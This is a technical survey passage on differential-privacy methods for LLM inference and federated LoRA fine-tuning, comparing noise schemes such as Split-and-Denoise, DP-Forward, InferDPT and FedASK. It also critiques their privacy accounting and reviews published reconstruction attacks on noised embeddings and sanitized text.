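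The provider compensates for some of the noise with a soft prompt, a set of 100 trained vectors that it places before the customer's text and that the model processes like tokens. During training, the provider adjusts only these vectors, using noised text, so that the model handles noised input better in general. The provider doesn't need to know the noise in any particular query, and under the post-processing rule, adding the soft prompt doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

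Gu and colleagues found that the soft prompt cut perplexity from 2,739 to 17 on Wikipedia text with Llama3-8B and μ = 52. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each next token.

In a test of longer output, the models continued a passage, and each result was scored on how close its meaning was to that of the real continuation, with 1 as the maximum. The noise level was set by how many tokens an attacker could recover with a nearest-token lookup.

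| Tokens the attack recovered | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| 20% | 0.783 | 0.800 | 0.811 |
| 10% | 0.720 | 0.781 | 0.769 |
| 2% | 0.562 | 0.690 | 0.606 |

DialoGPT, a small and much older model, scored 0.520 on the same passages without noise, so 0.562 is a poor result. Some scores exceeded the unprotected baseline, probably because the provider had trained the soft prompt on text from the same dataset. With a soft prompt trained on general web text, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.768 when the attack recovered 20% of tokens and 0.602 when it recovered 2%. A customer with unusual private documents can expect scores closer to these.

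The saving in bandwidth is more certain. A text of 1,024 tokens takes up over 16 megabytes as full Llama3-8B embeddings. It takes up 16 kilobytes, about a thousandth as much, if each token is reduced to 128 one-bit numbers, and 64 kilobytes if those numbers are four-bit.

Gu and colleagues also put their rounding into Split-and-Denoise and compared it with the original noise. On QQP, with the attack recovering 2% of tokens, four-bit rounding plus a soft prompt reached an AUC of 0.716, compared with 0.673 for the original. Even one-bit rounding reached 0.686. When they reran the original with less noise, so that the attack recovered 40% of tokens, AUC fell slightly to 0.646. This is another hint that the provider's reply matters little in Split-and-Denoise.

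### Protecting a whole text

Split-and-Denoise and DEL protect each token separately, so the guarantee weakens as a text gets longer. *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) protects the whole sequence instead. It provides standard local differential privacy for any two texts up to a fixed length, even if they share no words. A privacy budget of 8 covers all 128 tokens together, whereas a token-level scheme that had to divide the same budget evenly would have only 0.06 per token.

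In DP-Forward, the customer runs the model up to some layer, treats the resulting grid of activations as one long vector, scales it to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise. The method allows "matrix-shaped" noise, which can vary across the grid's rows and columns in case some matter more to the task, but Du and colleagues found that equal noise everywhere worked best. Their main improvement is to calculate exactly how much noise the privacy guarantee needs. At one setting, an earlier matrix method required a noise variance of over 100 million.

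The table gives accuracy at judging whether film reviews are positive, using BERT-base. Without noise, it is 91.8%.

| ε for the whole text | Noise after the last layer | Noise on the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.9% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 77.4% | 59.5% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 65.5% |
| 16 | 91.9% | 73.5% |

The good results come from having the customer run all 12 layers and the provider run only the final classifier. After the last layer, the model reduces the text to one vector of 768 numbers. At the embedding stage, the same noise has to be added to 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers, each carrying a much fainter signal.

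Even the reported accuracy of 87.4% at ε = 8 looks too high. Two vectors of length 1 can be 2 apart, and Du and colleagues' formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2 to cover that distance at this ε. That noise would push about one in five vectors past the midpoint between two points 2 apart, so no classifier could separate positive from negative reviews more than about 80% of the time. The reported accuracy fits noise of about half that size, which the formula gives if the largest distance is taken to be 1. If that is what happened, the true ε in this row is about 19.

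Any scheme that protects a whole text also limits how accurately the provider can answer questions about it, because the answers are themselves information about the text. If a yes-or-no question has equally likely answers, a provider bound by ε = 1 can get it right at most 73% of the time, however good its model is. A long generated answer depends on many details of the prompt, so a provider that can't learn those details can't write it. This helps explain why DP-Forward offers only classification, and why designs that generate text protect single tokens rather than whole texts.

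Du and colleagues also tested the weaker, token-level guarantee. With noise on the embeddings, accuracy on long film reviews rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to about 70% at the same ε. For training, they also randomise the labels with a version of the coin-flipping method, because the provider can read them in Split-and-Privatize.

### Replacing words before sending

All the designs above need a provider that accepts vectors, but *InferDPT* (2023) is for closed models that accept only text. For each token in the prompt, the customer draws a random list of candidate tokens and picks a replacement from it, then sends the altered text as an ordinary prompt. For example, "Anna has type 2 diabetes" might become "Maria has type 3 asthma".

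The reply is about Maria's asthma, so the customer has to correct it. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) describes how a smaller language model on the customer's machine writes the final text from the original document, using the provider's reply as a reference. As with the denoiser, this step reveals nothing more to the provider as long as the result stays local. A customer that pastes the finished text into its next prompt has to protect that text as well.

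The local model knows the true prompt, which raises the same doubt as before about who is doing the work. Gu and colleagues tested InferDPT on continuing Wikipedia passages, with Llama3-8B as the provider's model:

| Local model | Local model alone | InferDPT with that local model |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.520 | 0.515 to 0.519 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.695 | 0.639 to 0.665 |
| Llama2-7B, compressed to 4 bits | 0.772 | 0.735 to 0.748 |

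In every case, the customer would have done slightly better without contacting the provider. The ranges cover noise levels at which an attacker recovered from 2% to 20% of the tokens, and less noise didn't reliably help. Using a stronger remote model didn't help either, as OPT-1.3B scored about the same with Qwen2.5-72B as the remote model. Sending the altered prompt and using the reply without repairing it scored below 0.5.

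Gu and colleagues are comparing InferDPT with their own system, and a small model can continue a passage fairly well. The provider's reply might be more useful for a question that needs knowledge the local model lacks, but changing one word in that kind of question, such as the name of a drug, can make the reply useless.

Cape, which Wu, Dai and colleagues published in 2025, also replaces words with similar ones, taking the surrounding words into account. This should help avoid replacements that make no sense in the sentence, such as "type 2 asthma". Gu and colleagues group it with methods designed for classification and similar tasks, which don't extend well to long generated answers.

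### What the provider has to supply

| Design | Unit protected | What the customer runs | What it needs from the provider | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-and-Denoise | One token | Embedding table and denoiser | Both of these, and a service that accepts vectors | Text embeddings, used for classification |
| DEL | One token | Embedding table and encoder | Both of these, a decoder, a soft prompt and a service that accepts vectors | Long generated answers |
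| DP-Forward | Whole text | All layers before the noise | Those layers, and a service that accepts vectors | Classification |
| InferDPT | One token | Word replacement and a local language model | Ordinary text access | Long generated answers |
| Cape | One token | Word replacement | Ordinary text access | Mainly classification |

A customer acting alone can use only InferDPT and Cape. The other designs are easier to use with an openly published model, because anyone can download its embedding table and early layers, and a customer with enough hardware could train its own denoiser. The customer would still need a host that accepts vectors instead of text. For DEL, the host would also have to run the decoder and add the soft prompt to each query.

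## Adding noise to adapters before they are uploaded

A customer that trains an adapter on its own machines can add noise before the provider receives anything, so that the server never gets the exact numbers that attacks on federated updates work from. Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FedLoRA*, describe the basic recipe:

1. The customer trains the two LoRA matrices, B and A, on its private data.
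2. It clips each matrix to a maximum length. The length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
3. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry of both matrices and uploads them.
4. The server combines the uploads and sends the result back for the next round.

Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately in step 4 would give the wrong answer. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one customer has B = 1 and A = 3 while another has B = 3 and A = 1. Both products are 3, so the average correction to the model should be 3. But B and A each average 2, and the product of those averages is 4. DP-FedLoRA avoids this error by placing the customers' B matrices side by side and stacking their A matrices vertically. The product of the two combined matrices equals the sum of the customers' products.

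### Noise multiplied by noise

The model uses only the product of the two matrices, so it also multiplies their noise. If the customer adds noise E to B and noise F to A, the server gets

(B + E)(A + F) = BA + BF + EA + EF

The first term is what the customer learned. The next two grow in proportion to the noise, but EF grows with its square.

For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 8 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, each entry of EF is the sum of eight products of two noise values. The standard deviation of each entry is therefore √8 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.00028. EF has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so its total length is 4,096 × 0.00028, or about 1.16.

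If the customer has clipped B and A to length 1, the signal BA has a length of at most 1, and only about 0.35 if its eight components are equally strong. The noise terms BF and EA each have a length of up to 0.64. The total noise has a length of about 1.5, which is already more than the signal, and EF is the largest part of it. Doubling the noise added to B and A to 0.02 doubles BF and EA but quadruples EF to 4.6.

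LoRA still does better than full fine-tuning when the noise is small. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to all 16.8 million entries of the full matrix would give a total noise length of 41. If both methods use the same standard deviation, EF, the product of the two adapter noise matrices, exceeds the full-matrix noise only when that standard deviation reaches about 0.35. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the same crossover on a smaller matrix.

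The noise in DP-FedLoRA was much larger than the signal. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with B and A clipped to 0.1, so one customer's BA had a length of at most 0.01. At rank 32, they report a total noise variance of 151 in the combined product, corresponding to a length of about 12.3. That matches the EF terms of two customers almost exactly. The variance doubled each time the rank doubled, from 38 at rank 8 to 606 at rank 128.

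A length of 12.3 spread over a whole weight matrix is only about 0.003 per entry, which may be why the model kept working. When the training method simply averaged updates, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 44.6% to 42.5%, and its score on CRASS, a test of counterfactual reasoning, fell from 38% to 23%. Nearly all the CRASS scores are multiples of 1/44, so that test probably had only 44 questions. Xu and colleagues don't report how the model scored before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these results how much of what customers taught it survived the noise.

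### Freezing A

The simplest remedy is to leave one matrix alone. FFA-LoRA, which *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) introduced, gives every customer the same random A and never changes it. Customers train and upload only B, and the product becomes

(B + E)A = BA + EA

A contains no noise for E to multiply. Averaging also becomes exact because every customer's B multiplies the same A. The upload is half the size.

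The disadvantage is that the adapter can respond to only a small part of its input. With rank 8, A reduces a vector of 4,096 numbers to eight random combinations, and anything in the input that they don't capture can't affect the correction. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* that this leaves an error that training can't remove, whose size depends on how much of the ideal correction lies outside the directions in A.

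Freezing A can reduce performance only slightly. In Liu and colleagues' tests without noise, it lowered an image model's score by 1.6 percentage points on one dataset and raised a language model's score by 0.9 points.

### FedASK's two-stage sketch

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, tried to keep the low noise of FFA-LoRA without its restriction. In their system, FedASK, customers also train only B during a round, adding noise at every training step. The server then works out new versions of both matrices:

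1. Each customer multiplies its BA by a random matrix that everyone shares and uploads the result, called a sketch, which is much smaller than BA.
2. The server adds up the sketches, finds the main output directions of the combined update and sends these back.
3. Each customer uploads a second sketch, which describes its own update in terms of those directions.
4. The server adds these up and splits the total into a new B and a new A of the original rank.

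With large enough sketches, this recovers the exact average of the customers' products, except for the error introduced by the final reduction in rank. Wen and colleagues argue that the method also keeps A from being tied to its initial value, because the server rewrites A after every round.

The algebra doesn't support this for the private version. All customers start the round with the same A and leave it unchanged, so the average of their products BA is the average B multiplied by that A. For example, if A is the single row (1, 0), every customer's BA has zeros in its second column, and so does the average. The new A will also have a zero in that column, no matter how the server splits the average. The server can rescale and recombine the rows of A, but it can't add a direction that the first A lacked. Private FedASK therefore has the same restriction as FFA-LoRA.

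FedASK still scored higher than FFA-LoRA, so the rescaling may make training easier. The learning rate may also have helped in some tests, since FedASK's private version used twice the learning rate of the competing methods in repeat runs with Llama-2-13B.

### Alternating between B and A

Liu and colleagues propose LA-LoRA, which trains both matrices in alternating steps. The customer updates B with noise in one step and A with noise in the next, continuing for 20 steps before uploading. An older method, RoLoRA, switches between them only once per round.

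Liu and colleagues say that alternating eliminates EF, the product of the two noises, but this is true only within a single step, when just one matrix receives new noise. The first step adds noise to B and the second adds it to A, so the product of the two matrices then contains EF again. Over 20 steps, each matrix receives noise ten times instead of 20, which halves the length of EF. Alternating also helps because each gradient is computed with the noise already in the other matrix and can partly correct for it.

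LA-LoRA also smooths the noisy gradients by replacing each number with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours on each side. The weights are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. This cuts independent noise roughly in half, but it also blurs the signal unless neighbouring numbers tend to be similar. It isn't obvious why they would be, since the order of the numbers in a model's vectors is largely arbitrary. Smoothing nevertheless improved accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points on four language tasks, and by 9 points on a difficult image task.

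Kim and colleagues developed AS-LoRA, which chooses between A and B separately for each layer in each round. It estimates which choice would reduce the error more, with a penalty for directions in which the error curves sharply. They found that no fixed schedule was best on every task.

### Accuracy under noise

The table compares each method with ordinary LoRA and FFA-LoRA at the same stated ε. GLUE is a standard set of language-understanding tasks, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. All scores are percentages.

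| Method | Model and test | ε | Method without noise | Ordinary LoRA with noise | FFA-LoRA with noise | Method with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedLoRA | Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 25 | 44.6 | | | 42.5 |
| FedASK | Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 1 | 46.2 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 45.8 |
| FedASK | Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 1 | 50.0 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 22.7 |
| LA-LoRA | RoBERTa-base, four GLUE tasks | 1 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
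| LA-LoRA | Llama-2-7B, four GLUE tasks | 1 | | 88.1 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| AS-LoRA | RoBERTa-large, six language scores | 3 | | 73.1 | 74.2 | 82.8 |

Noise lowers accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. FedASK's MMLU score was nearly the same at ε = 1, at ε = 6 and without noise, probably because MMLU mostly tests what the model knew before fine-tuning. On GSM8K, noise reduced the number of correct answers by more than half. A customer that wants to teach a model something difficult will probably see a drop closer to the one on GSM8K.

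FedASK's lead over FFA-LoRA on MMLU is also less certain than it appears in the table. Over five repeat runs at ε = 1, the gap averaged 1.6 points, down from 3.0, and FFA-LoRA's average had a standard error of 1.4.

On RoBERTa-base, LA-LoRA beat ordinary LoRA by 2.4 points with noise and 2.5 points without it, so its advantage there seems to have little to do with privacy. Noise did widen the gap on images with the Swin-B model on Tiny-ImageNet, where ordinary LoRA fell from 81% without noise to 30% at ε = 1, while LA-LoRA fell from 83% to 61%.

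Results for the older methods vary widely between papers. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, FFA-LoRA scored 87% at ε = 3 in Liu and colleagues' tests and 68% in Kim and colleagues', even though Kim and colleagues used a larger model. They also had fewer customers and different training settings, and their four runs of FFA-LoRA varied by about 12 points. A new method's lead over FFA-LoRA may therefore reflect how well FFA-LoRA was tuned for the comparison as much as the new method itself.

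### One record or a whole customer

The term "differentially private federated learning" is used for two different guarantees. A record-level guarantee applies to any two datasets that differ in one record, so it hides whether a clinic trained on a particular note. A customer-level guarantee applies even if the clinic's whole dataset is replaced or removed, so it also hides what the notes have in common.

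A record-level guarantee weakens when several records concern the same person. If ten of a clinic's notes are about Anna and ε is 1 for each note, ε for all ten together is 10. An observer who thinks it equally likely that Anna's notes were or weren't in the training data could become 99.995% sure, compared with 73% for a single note. The clinic can fix this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record and clipping their combined gradient. This requires more noise, so the clinic would need more patients to keep the same accuracy.

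When the customer is one person with a phone, all the records are about that person, so the customer-level guarantee is usually the one that matters. A company that wants to hide what kind of work it does also needs this stronger guarantee, because a classifier like Rane's relies on what the records have in common.

DP-FedLoRA, FedASK, LA-LoRA and AS-LoRA all define their guarantees for single records. In DP-FedLoRA, however, the customer clips the finished matrix, and there is no proof that one record changes it by less than the clipping limit allows. The noise therefore has to hide the largest change the limit allows. That change is the same whether the customer replaces one record or all of them, so noise added correctly at upload gives a customer-level guarantee.

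*Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) tested customer-level privacy and found that noise harmed full fine-tuning much more than LoRA. Ordinary LoRA was also more accurate than FFA-LoRA, which freezes A. One possible reason is that EF was small at the noise levels tested, so freezing A would have restricted FFA-LoRA with little benefit.

### Whom the noise protects against

A small ε may apply only to people who see the finished model, and not to the server, which receives each customer's upload separately.

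Liu and colleagues state both guarantees. If outsiders face a budget of ε, the server faces

ε × √(N / q)

where N is the number of customers and q is the share who take part in each round. The language tests had 20 customers, with a fifth taking part each time, so the factor is √100 = 10. The ε of 1 in the table is therefore an ε of 10 against the provider. By the same formula, a customer that wanted ε = 1 against the provider would need ten times as much noise, and Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy at that level.

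Wen and colleagues' stated budget also covers only the final matrices. Their proof shows that adding several customers' noisy updates together divides the privacy loss per round, on the scale they use for accounting, by the number of customers taking part. The server sees the updates before they are combined, so the privacy loss to the server isn't reduced in this way. Outsiders also don't know which customers took part in a round, which further lowers the budget that applies to them. Both gaps come from the way central noise improves accuracy, which is by letting each customer add less noise and rely on everyone else's to help hide them.

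The protection FFA-LoRA gives a customer depends on the version. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* describes FFA-LoRA as designed for local privacy. But *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) gives a version with no protection from the server, because customers upload their exact B matrices and the server then clips them and adds the noise.

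| Method | What the guarantee hides | Who adds the noise, and when | Does the stated ε hold against the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedLoRA | One record as stated, a whole dataset by design | Customer, at upload | Intended to, but the noise is too weak |
| FFA-LoRA, as Liu and colleagues tested it | One record | Customer, at each training step | No, the server's ε is 10 times larger |
| FFA-LoRA with server noise | A customer's whole upload | Server, after receiving it | No protection |
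| FedASK | One record | Customer, at each training step | No, the server's guarantee is weaker |
| LA-LoRA | One record | Customer, at each training step | No, the server's ε is 10 times larger |

DP-FedLoRA's noise is too weak to provide the stated ε of 25, for two reasons. Xu and colleagues set the sensitivity to the clipping limit C instead of 2C, and they use the standard formula for Gaussian noise, which guarantees privacy only for ε below 1. The reported noise variance implies δ = 1/100,000 and a standard deviation of 0.19C. Two matrices at opposite ends of the allowed range are more than ten standard deviations apart, so an observer could tell them apart almost every time. The correct ε is about 96 for one upload of one matrix.

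### Noise once or at every step

The customer can add noise either once to the finished adapter or to every gradient during training. Adding it once is simpler and works with any training method, but it reduces accuracy far more for the same ε.

Suppose a clinic with 8,000 notes trains only B, in one layer of a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. At rank 8, B has 32,768 entries. If the clinic clips B to length 1 and adds noise once for ε = 2 and δ = 1/100,000, each entry needs noise with a standard deviation of about 4. The total noise then has a length of about 720, compared with at most 1 for the clipped B.

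Suppose the clinic instead trains for 400 steps on batches of 128 notes. It clips each note's gradient to length 1, adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to their sum, and divides by 128. This also gives an ε of roughly 2. In one step, the noise has a length of about 1.4, still longer than the averaged gradient, but independent noise partly cancels across steps. After 400 steps the noise has grown 20-fold, to about 28, while the signal could have grown 400-fold if the gradients all pointed the same way. Real gradients agree less, but the ratio of signal to noise is still much better than one to 720.

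The price is a narrower guarantee. The 400 noisy steps hide one note, while the noise at upload hides the clinic's entire dataset.

Random sampling also provides much of the privacy. A record that isn't in a batch can't affect that training step, and an observer doesn't know which records were used. In LA-LoRA's test on MNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs, the noise for ε = 1 was about a fifth of the clipping limit. An observer who saw one noisy gradient sum and knew everything else that went into it could tell whether a particular record was included about 99.5% of the time. The total privacy loss stays low because an average customer had about 20,000 records and drew at most 6,400 of them during training, so most records were never used.

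Adding noise during training protects the upload only if the privacy accounting covers every calculation that uses private data. In *SDFLoRA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), each customer trains a shared adapter with noise and uploads it, and trains a private adapter without noise and keeps it. The private adapter never leaves the customer's machine, but it can still affect the upload because the customer runs both adapters together when calculating the shared one's gradients. Changing one record changes the private adapter, which can then change the gradient of every other record in the next batch. The usual proof holds only if each record affects only its own gradient, so it doesn't apply here.

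AS-LoRA has a similar gap. Kim and colleagues argue that choosing between A and B doesn't weaken privacy, because the choice depends only on gradients that already contain noise. But customers measure the error again on their private data to estimate how sharply it curves, and they upload a score based on the result. The post-processing rule doesn't cover that measurement.

### The budget over many rounds

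Privacy budgets add up over repeated uploads, but with Gaussian noise the total at first grows only roughly with the square root of the number of uploads. The table is for a customer that clips each upload to length C and adds noise with a standard deviation of 20C, with δ = 1/100,000 overall. The last column is the highest chance that an observer could correctly guess which of two equally likely datasets the customer used.

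| Uploads | Simple sum of ε | Actual total ε | Best possible guess between two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 52% |
| 25 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 100 | 34 | 4.4 | 69% |
| 400 | 136 | 10 | 84% |

To keep the total privacy loss fixed, the customer has to increase the noise with the square root of the number of uploads, so 100 uploads need ten times the noise of one. In LA-LoRA's formula, ε likewise grows with the square root of the total number of training steps. Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for 4,000 rounds. If two of ten customers took part in each round, as in their tests with uneven data, each customer uploaded about 800 times.

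Xu and colleagues don't add up the privacy budget across uploads. Two of 20 customers take part in each of 200 rounds, so each customer uploads about 20 times, each time sending two noisy matrices for every weight matrix it adapts. Even at the stated ε of 25 per noisy matrix, the simple sum is about 1,000 for a single weight matrix. The slower growth in the table does little to reduce this total, because it depends on each upload having a small budget.

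Customers can choose how much noise to add, but more noise makes the shared adapter worse for everyone. *WinFLoRA* (2026) handles differences in noise between customers by adapting how the server combines their adapters. A customer can also limit its total privacy loss by taking part in fewer rounds. It should choose the number of rounds before training starts, because the noise it adds to the first upload depends on how many uploads will follow.

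## How the noise holds up against attackers who know the mechanism

Most tests of Split-and-Privatize, Split-and-Denoise and DEL used a weak attacker, who looks up the token nearest to each noised vector and ignores the rest of the sentence. A stronger attacker combines knowledge of the noise with a language model's estimate of which words are likely. How much this attacker can recover depends partly on how tightly the stated privacy budget limits leakage.

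### How context weakens the vocabulary bound

For one token among 50,000, local differential privacy caps an attacker's confidence at 5.6% when ε = 8 and 76% when ε = 12. This vocabulary bound assumes that all the tokens are equally likely beforehand, which isn't true of words in real text. If the attacker initially gives the right token a probability p, the ceiling becomes

p · e^ε / (p · e^ε + 1 − p)

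| Initial probability of the right token | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.2% | 75% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 36% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 73% | 98% | 99.97% | 99.999% |

After "Anna has type 2", a language model would give "diabetes" well over a 50% chance, so the bottom row applies. Those earlier words are noised too, but the attacker can use whatever it recovers of them to estimate p for the next word.

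Repetition also weakens the bound. If a note mentions Anna five times and the customer adds separate noise each time at ε = 3, the total budget is 15 against an attacker who can tell that the five positions hold the same name. The attacker's maximum chance of identifying one name among 50,000 then rises from 0.04% to 98.5%. The customer could instead choose one replacement for the name and reuse it, but the provider would then see which positions match.

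The budgets for all the words in a document add up in the same way. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) calculates the totals for three collections of text. At ε = 1 per word, the average total budget is 208 for a Yelp review, 304 for a post on a mental health forum, and 77 for an email from the Enron company archive. A budget of 208 allows the noised text to shift an attacker's odds between two possible original reviews by a factor of up to about 10⁹⁰.

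A customer can instead fix the total for each document and divide it among the words, as Meisenbacher and colleagues did in their tests. Every document then has the same formal guarantee, but longer documents get more noise per word. With a total of 77, each word in a seven-word email gets a budget of 11, which would barely protect the email, while each word in a 770-word email gets 0.1, which would probably make it unreadable.

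### What η = 50 allows

Under the metric privacy used in Split-and-Privatize and Split-and-Denoise, η = 50 lets the odds between two tokens at distance 1 shift by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. An attacker who started by giving the right token a one-in-a-billion chance could end up with odds of five trillion to one in its favour. The guarantee rules out almost nothing at this setting, so any protection comes from how the noise usually behaves.

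The noise usually protects tokens much better than in the worst case. RoBERTa-large, the model in most of the Split-and-Privatize tests, has embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Noise at η = 50 has an average length of about 20, but its standard deviation along the line between two tokens is only √1,025 / 50, or about 0.64. For two equally likely tokens at distance 1, even an attacker who knows the noise distribution would identify the right token only 78% of the time. The factor of e⁵⁰ arises only when the noise points almost exactly along that line, which hardly ever happens in 1,024 dimensions.

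How well this works depends on how far apart real tokens are, which can be roughly estimated from the Split-and-Privatize results on film reviews. If every token had 27 neighbours, each at distance 2.75 and in unrelated directions, the noise would change 52% of tokens at η = 45, 35% at η = 50, 13% at η = 60 and 3.5% at η = 70. These figures are all within 1.5 percentage points of the measured shares for one noised copy. Real tokens vary, and their neighbours' directions are related, but the close fit suggests that typical distances to nearby tokens are between two and three.

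At distance 2.75, the formal bound for η = 50 is a factor of about 10⁶⁰. The customer would need η = 0.36 to reduce that factor to e. The noise along the line between two neighbours would then be about 32 times the distance between them, which would make the vector of little use to the provider's model.

The estimate also suggests why context is so useful to an attacker. At η = 50, an attacker choosing between the true token and a single neighbour would be right 98% of the time. The noise hides a third of the tokens mainly because each has many neighbours it could be mistaken for. If the rest of the sentence ruled out all but three of the 27 neighbours, the share of tokens hidden would fall from 35% to about 5%.

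Larger models may have the same problem. In *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services*, Ye, Luo and colleagues mixed the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens in random proportions and looked up the token nearest to the result. With up to eight tokens in the mix, the nearest was almost always one of the originals. For Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-14B, this remained true with 32 tokens. They conclude that the embeddings are so sparse that only large amounts of noise can hide a token, although their test doesn't measure the distances between embeddings. They also conclude that this much noise badly damages performance on hard tasks such as mathematics.

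Running a few layers before adding noise may not help much. Ye and colleagues ran a passage about Apple through ten layers of Llama-3-8B, treated the activations as embeddings, and looked up the nearest tokens. This recovered all but a few words, because the early layers had barely changed the vectors' directions within the space of embeddings.

### Adding a language model to the attack

Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025), in *BeamClean*, built an attack that uses context in this way. Their attacker has the noised embeddings and the model's embedding table, but not the rest of the model or the amount of noise. The attack works through the text from left to right, keeping a shortlist of possible openings. It scores each possible next token as

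score so far × probability of the noised vector given the token × probability of the token given the earlier words

The attack computes the second factor from an estimate of the noise, which it updates as it goes, and the third from a small language model. Suppose the vector after "Anna has type 2" fits "asthma" 20 times better than "diabetes". If the language model assigns "diabetes" 9,000 times the probability of "asthma" in that position, the combined odds are still 450 to 1 in favour of "diabetes".

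The table compares this attack with a nearest-token lookup. The first three rows give the share of tokens recovered, and the last gives the share of complete personal details, such as names.

| Text | Noise | Stated ε | Nearest-token lookup | BeamClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, Llama-3.2-1B embeddings | Laplace | 8.5 | 18% | 86% |
| News sentences, Llama-3.2-1B embeddings | Gaussian | 15 | 42% | 74% |
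| News sentences, GPT-2 embeddings | Laplace | 9.6 | 17% | 77% |
| User prompts containing personal details | Laplace | 8.5 | 1.9% | 60% |

A customer who tested the prompts with only the nearest-token lookup would believe the noise hid 98% of the personal details, when it hid 40%. In the GPT-2 test, the attacker's language model came from a different family than the model under attack, so an attacker doesn't need a matching one. But Kale and colleagues made that test easier for the attacker by limiting the vocabulary to tokens that appear in the news dataset.

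The stated values of ε are probably far too low. The GPT-2 result appears to come from Laplace noise with a scale of 0.6, which at ε = 9.6 implies a sensitivity of about 5.8. For Laplace noise, sensitivity has to be the sum of the differences over all 768 numbers in the vector. If two tokens differed by only 5.8 in total, spread fairly evenly, each number would differ by less than 0.01, and the noise would be much larger than that. Even an attacker choosing between only two tokens would be right less than 60% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that recovers 77% of the text.

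The results make more sense if 5.8 is the straight-line distance between tokens. The correct sum would then be around 20 times larger, and so would ε. The Gaussian figure is also too low, because Kale and colleagues' formula for it holds only when ε is below 1.

BeamClean is therefore good evidence that nearest-token tests overstate protection, but poor evidence about what leaks at a true budget of 8.5. Laplace noise that met that budget would be about 20 times stronger and would leave little information in the vectors for either the attacker or the provider's model to use. Kale and colleagues, who work at Protopia AI, recommend that customers learn the noise from data and vary it with the input, but they didn't test their attack on that kind of noise.

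### Reconstructing sanitised text

Methods that replace words before sending a prompt, as InferDPT does, face similar attacks. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, derived the best possible guess for an attacker who knows the probability of each replacement. Ignoring context, the attacker should choose the original word x that maximises

Pr(replacement given x) × Pr(x)

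Suppose a method leaves "asthma" unchanged 40% of the time and turns "diabetes" into "asthma" 20% of the time. If diabetes comes up ten times as often as asthma in a clinic's notes, a note that now mentions asthma is five times as likely to have originally said "diabetes" as "asthma".

Tong and colleagues estimated word frequencies from 1,000 related sentences outside the set under attack. At ε = 4, their attack on the CusText+ method recovered 47.0% of the sensitive words in film reviews without using context. Adding a small language model to check the ten best candidates against the surrounding text raised this to 50.3%. The paper's headline figure of 46.4% is the improvement over an earlier attack, not the share of words recovered.

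CusText+ and similar methods choose each replacement from a short list of suitable words, which keeps the text readable but greatly reduces the number of possible originals. The vocabulary bound of 0.1% at ε = 4 therefore doesn't apply to them. If the list had 20 equally likely words, an attacker could be up to 74% sure of the original at the same ε.

The highest success rates come from Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*. They gave chatbots examples of original and sanitised text, then asked them to restore other passages. At ε = 12 per word, the success rate on Wikipedia text was 72% for Llama-2 70B, 91% for GPT-4o and 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pang and colleagues attribute these rates to the models' having seen the original passages in training. A clinic's private notes shouldn't be in a model's training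 data, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the noise would protect them. They are more relevant to a customer whose prompts quote published text or leaked documents.

An attacker may care more about who wrote a text than about its exact words. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of ten people wrote a Yelp review, after a method called SanText+ had replaced the words it rated most sensitive. The budget averaged ε = 1 per word. They then asked chatbots to restore the sanitised reviews and ran the classifiers again.

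| Version of the reviews | Attacker trained on ordinary reviews | Attacker trained on reviews processed the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | |
| Sanitised | 43% | 83% |
| Sanitised, then restored by GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 69% |
| Sanitised, then restored by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 79% |

Knowing the mechanism nearly doubled the attacker's success on sanitised reviews, from 43% to 83%. Testing against an attacker trained only on clean text can therefore make a defence look much better than it is.

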